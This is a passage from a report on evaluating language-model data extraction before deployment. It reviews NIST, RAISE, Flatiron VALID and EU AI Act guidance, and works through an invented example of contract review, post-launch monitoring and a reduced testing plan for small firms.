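| Ending contracts, grants or benefits | No | The harm may be irreversible and hard to price |

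## What an evaluation should report before deployment

A buyer needs other figures when the average error rate isn't enough to decide whether to deploy a system. Each figure takes time to measure, so an evaluator should include only those that will affect a decision.

### What to report and which decision it serves

| Item | What to give | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Field and document accuracy | Both figures, and the number of fields per document | How many records will need correcting |
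| Errors by severity | The count in each class, with a 95% upper limit for the worst class | Whether to deploy, and which fields people must check |
| Rare categories and document types | A separate result and sample size for each | Which documents to keep away from the system |
| Repeated runs | The share of errors that recur on every run | Whether to compare several runs or look for a single cause |
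| Reference answers | Who wrote them, from which documents, and how often two people disagreed | How far to trust the other figures |
| Residual error rate | Errors left after checks and review, with the worst class counted separately | Whether the safeguards are good enough |
| Live sampling | Sample size, frequency and the result that triggers a stop | When to switch the system off |

These figures apply to one version of the system, so the report also has to name the model, the prompt and the date. For example, *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) describes a dataset extracted from hospital discharge summaries. The researchers stopped changing the extraction system before three doctors compared its output with the source text. Accuracy ranged from 92.2% to 99.8% depending on the section of the summary, and the paper gives a margin of error for each section.

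One study chose its sample size with the usual formula for a percentage, *n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*², where *p* is the expected accuracy and *m* the margin of error. With an accuracy of 80% and a margin of 6 points, *n* is 171. That is enough to estimate an average, but even if the sample contained no severe errors, the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as 1.7%. An evaluator who cares about severe errors should first decide what rate is tolerable and then calculate the sample size from it.

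The report should also state which documents the result is meant to cover. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the items in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all similar items. A firm about to process next year's contracts needs generalised accuracy, which has a wider confidence interval because the test contains only some of the similar items.

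Repeated runs show whether errors are systematic. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The results for each question were fairly consistent from run to run when the questions were about small tables of data, but varied more when they were about logical validity. Taking a majority vote across runs is therefore more likely to help with the logic questions.

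The source of the reference answers matters even when the answers are of high quality. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, they came from a hospital cancer registry in North Carolina, where certified specialists enter the data. The registry also records patients' first treatment at other facilities. If the model doesn't receive those facilities' records, it will appear to omit values it could not have found.

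### What existing guidance asks for

No single piece of guidance covers the whole list. The closest is VALID, a framework from Flatiron Health, a company that supplies data on cancer patients to researchers. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, set out its three parts:

1. Compare each extracted variable with what human experts extracted, and break the results down by demographic group.
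2. Run automatic checks for values that are implausible or contradict each other.
3. Repeat a known analysis with the extracted data and see whether the result is the same.

A medical journal published the framework in March 2026, according to Flatiron Health's *Ensuring reliability of curated EHR-derived data* (2026).

Cohen (2025), in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, explains why Flatiron added the third part, which is the most unusual. A date wrong by a few days barely affects a variable's score, but it can put a patient's treatment before the diagnosis. Good scores across all patients can also hide poor ones for patients on a particular drug. Medical Economics (2025) reports that in one application, Flatiron compared the model with two human experts who had worked on the same records. That comparison can show how often people disagree, which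 most of the medical studies left out.

VALID suits a company that sells finished datasets. Repeating a known survival analysis tests whether the data are good enough for similar research, but the results can match even when many individual records are wrong, because errors can cancel out. A firm paying invoices has no published result to reproduce, though it could compare extracted totals with its ledger. Cohen's checklist for data buyers covers the reference data and accuracy in subgroups, but not the severity of errors, agreement between repeated runs or checks after launch.

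The RAISE recommendations (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis) cover systematic reviews. According to slides hosted by the US National Academies, the first version appeared in September 2024 as one paper and became three papers in summer 2025, and the team has since updated the second version twice and submitted it to a journal. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide from the software vendor Nested Knowledge, dates the version it summarises to April 2026.

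Four organisations that publish systematic reviews, including Cochrane, endorsed the aims of RAISE in a joint statement in November 2025. According to the UBC Wiki's summary, the statement allows reviewers to use AI if they can show that it doesn't compromise the review's rigour. It also calls for human oversight, full reporting of any AI use that makes or suggests judgements, and public information from developers about their tools.

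Under these principles, the reviewer is responsible, not the software company. But none of the statement's key messages sets an acceptable error rate or a minimum test size. The National Academies slides include the question of what constitutes "acceptable validation" of a tool. Two review teams could therefore follow the statement and still disagree about whether a model that gets 92% of values right is good enough.

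NIST's guidance is more statistical. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft AI 800-2 in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. In July, an international network of government evaluation bodies still linked to that draft in its guidance. AI 800-2 covers only benchmarks that software scores automatically, and NIST acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective.

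The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual items. It mentions measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) proposes that NIST also recommend reporting how severe failures are, since an average counts a wrongly formatted answer the same as a deleted database. It also calls for repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision.

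The comment draws on the researchers' own tests of 14 models. The researchers ran each task five times and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. The systems were agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, so the finding may not hold for extraction. The researchers also recommend their own framework, but their argument about severity doesn't depend on either point.

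*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends that evaluators compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample and record every change they make to a test while developing it. But it leaves out how to interpret results, which a firm has to do to decide whether an error rate is acceptable.

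NIST's newest draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own goals. This flexibility suits document processing, but the firm still has to choose what to measure. Comments on the draft closed in October.

The accuracy rules in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act are binding, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. In the instructions for use, the provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require separate results for errors of different severity, so a provider could declare 99% field accuracy without revealing which fields contain the errors. Other articles fill some of these gaps by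 requiring risk management, testing against thresholds set in advance, human oversight and monitoring after sale.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

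Many extraction tools will not fall under Article 15. Narrow procedural tasks can be exempt even in a high-risk field, unless the system profiles people. The Act's introductory text gives turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting incoming documents into categories as examples of such tasks. The exemption makes sense for routine filing but is harder to defend when officials act on the extracted values with little further checking, as may have happened with the VA's contracts.

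### A specimen report on 50,000 contracts a year

In an invented example, a hospital group wants a language model to extract ten fields from each of 50,000 contracts a year. The group's payment software will pay a supplier's invoices until their total reaches the contract value the model extracted. If the model overstates that value, the group may pay for work it never agreed to.

Before the test, the group defines three classes of error. A minor error, such as a misspelt supplier name, costs $10 to fix. A moderate error, such as a wrong notice period, costs $40 on average. A severe error is a contract value overstated by at least 10%, which causes an average loss of $5,000.

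The group tests 1,000 random contracts, of which 50 are amendments to earlier contracts. Because amendments seem risky, it tests 200 more of them. The report reads as follows:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System | Named model version and prompt, unchanged during the test |
| Field accuracy | 9,900 of 10,000 fields (99.0%) |
| Document accuracy | 924 of 1,000 contracts (92.4%) |
| Accuracy of the contract value field | 991 of 1,000 (99.1%) |
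| Minor errors | 39 |
| Moderate errors | 57 |
| Severe errors | 4 in 1,000 contracts (0.4%, upper limit 0.9%) |
| Severe errors in amendments, both samples | 20 in 250 (8%, upper limit 11%) |
| Severe errors in other contracts | 0 in 950 (upper limit 0.3%) |
| Five runs on the 200 extra amendments | 15 of 16 severe errors recurred every time |
| Reference answers | Two people extracted each contract without seeing the output, and a third settled differences |
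| Recheck of 500 fields on which model and reference agreed | No mistakes (upper limit 0.6%) |
| Trial of human review | Reviewers corrected 18 of 20 severe errors |

The severity count gives a reason to worry about contract values that a table of field scores would not show, because contract values are slightly more accurate than the average field. At a severe error rate of 0.4%, the group should expect 200 severe errors a year, all of them in the 2,500 amendments if the sample is typical.

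The errors all occur because an amendment that lowers a contract's value usually states both the old value and the new one, and the model sometimes returns the old one. A source check would accept the old value because it appears in the amendment, and a vote of five runs would nearly always return it too.

The group estimates that the model would save $9 per contract in staff time. It compares using the output directly with having someone read every contract value before seeing the model's answer. This reading takes two minutes and costs about $1 per contract.

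| Per year | No review | Every contract value reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Minor and moderate errors | −$133,500 | −$133,500 |
| Severe errors | −$1,000,000 | −$100,000 |
| Cost of review | $0 | −$50,000 |
| Net result | −$683,500 | $166,500 |

The group therefore decides not to deploy the model without review of contract values, even though it extracts 99% of fields correctly. The calculation favors the existing clerks because it assumes they never make a mistake.

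Review would be worth its cost even if the true rate of severe errors were only 0.1%. Those errors would cost $250,000 a year, and review would prevent $225,000 of that for $50,000. It is less certain that deploying the model is worthwhile, because twenty errors are too few to measure the reviewers precisely. They might be catching only 72% of severe errors, in which case about 57 would get through each year and the group would lose about $16,500.

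Reviewing only the amendments would cost $2,500 instead of $50,000, but the test results don't yet justify doing so. None of the 950 other contracts had a severe error, but the rate among such contracts could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 150 errors a year. Reviewing them is worth the cost if more than one in 4,500 has a severe error, since reviewers who catch 90% of these errors save an average of $4,500 for each one that occurs. To show that the rate is lower than that, the group needs to review about 15,000 of these contracts without finding a severe error, which will take nearly four months if it reviews everything.

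The group could also rewrite the prompt to tell the model to return the new value. That might remove most of the severe errors, but the group would need to test the new prompt on amendments it hasn't used before. Even if the model made no severe errors on 200 new amendments, its true rate of severe errors on amendments could be as high as 1.5%.

### Monitoring after launch

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for NIST on how organisations watch AI systems after launch. They found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary but little on how to do it, with open questions including how often to monitor and how much to automate. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* points out that this lack of agreement is awkward for companies subject to the EU's AI Act, which makes monitoring compulsory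 for high-risk systems.

A workable plan for extraction needs a number to watch and a threshold. The hospital group already reviews every contract value, so its reviewers should find about 15 severe errors a month (200 × 90% ÷ 12). The group could stop the automatic loading of contract values in any month when they find 25 or more. If the error rate hasn't changed, chance alone would trigger a stop in about one month in 100. If the rate doubled, the chance of a stop in the first month would be 84%.

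A low count is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model has improved or that the reviewers have become less careful. A second person should therefore extract the value from 50 random amendments each month without seeing the reviewed record. Over a year, those amendments should include about 48 of the model's severe errors. The share of these that the reviewers corrected gives a much better estimate of their accuracy than the 20 errors in the trial.

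The other nine fields need a separate sample because nobody reviews them. If the group checks 100 random contracts a month, it should find about eight with an error. An alarm set at 15 would go off by chance in about one month in 100, but would have only a slightly better than even chance of catching a doubling of the error rate in the first month. That is acceptable for errors with minor consequences, but too slow for errors in contract values.

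The plan should also name the person who can stop the system and describe what happens after a shutdown. Here, clerks would go back to extracting contract values by hand until someone found the cause. A new model version or prompt should trigger a fresh test even if no alarm has gone off.

### A cheaper version for small users

One objection is that few organisations can afford this much testing. In the specimen, two people each spend 20 minutes on each of 1,200 contracts, which takes 800 hours and costs $24,000, about 5% of the hospital group's first-year saving in staff time. At the same rate, a firm with 500 contracts a year would save only $4,500 annually, so the test would cost more than five years' savings.

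The objection holds for the full test. A small firm needs as many documents as a large one to rule out a given error rate, and it may not have that many. There is also no agreed minimum. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends balancing statistical power against budget, and says it is an open question whether evaluations that use less computing power count as good practice.

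A vendor could run the full test once and publish it for all its customers, as the joint statement on RAISE encourages developers to do. This would help customers with common document types. But vendors' rankings have contradicted each other, and a published test may not include anything like a small firm's most unusual contracts.

A small firm can avoid most of the cost by not trying to measure its rarest errors at all. If a person checks every value that could cause a severe loss, the firm doesn't need to know precisely how often the model gets it wrong. A reduced version might look like this:

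1. List the fields in which one error could cost more than the firm can easily absorb. A person reads those values from every document before seeing the model's answer.
2. Check every field in 60 random documents and in 20 of the most unusual ones, such as amendments and poor scans.
3. Run the 20 unusual documents through the model a second time and have software list the differences.
4. Before looking at the results, write down what would rule the system out.
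5. Keep a log of every correction, and check another 20 documents whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of documents changes.

For 500 contracts with one critical field, the first step takes about 17 hours a year and costs $500. The 80 documents take one person about 27 hours and cost $800. Together they cost $1,300, which leaves $3,200 of the $4,500 saving in the first year. If no error of a given kind appears in the 60 random documents, its rate is probably below 5%. That could still mean up to 25 such errors a year, which is tolerable only because a person checks the critical field.

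A small sample can reveal more faults if the firm draws it in two stages. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025) describes such a check of hospital data. The researchers first sampled patients fairly broadly, then used what they had learned to choose whom to check next. They found that the extraction software, which was not a language model, worked on the assumption that every patient visit included vital signs. For 23 of 52 patients, they also found additional information about a blood test that was often missing from the data. A small firm can do the same by checking 30 documents first and choosing the rest from the type with the most errors, as long as it doesn't then treat the combined error rate as an estimate for all its documents.

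For low-stakes uses such as filing receipts, the firm can skip the first step, check a few dozen records, and fix errors in the rest as people notice them.
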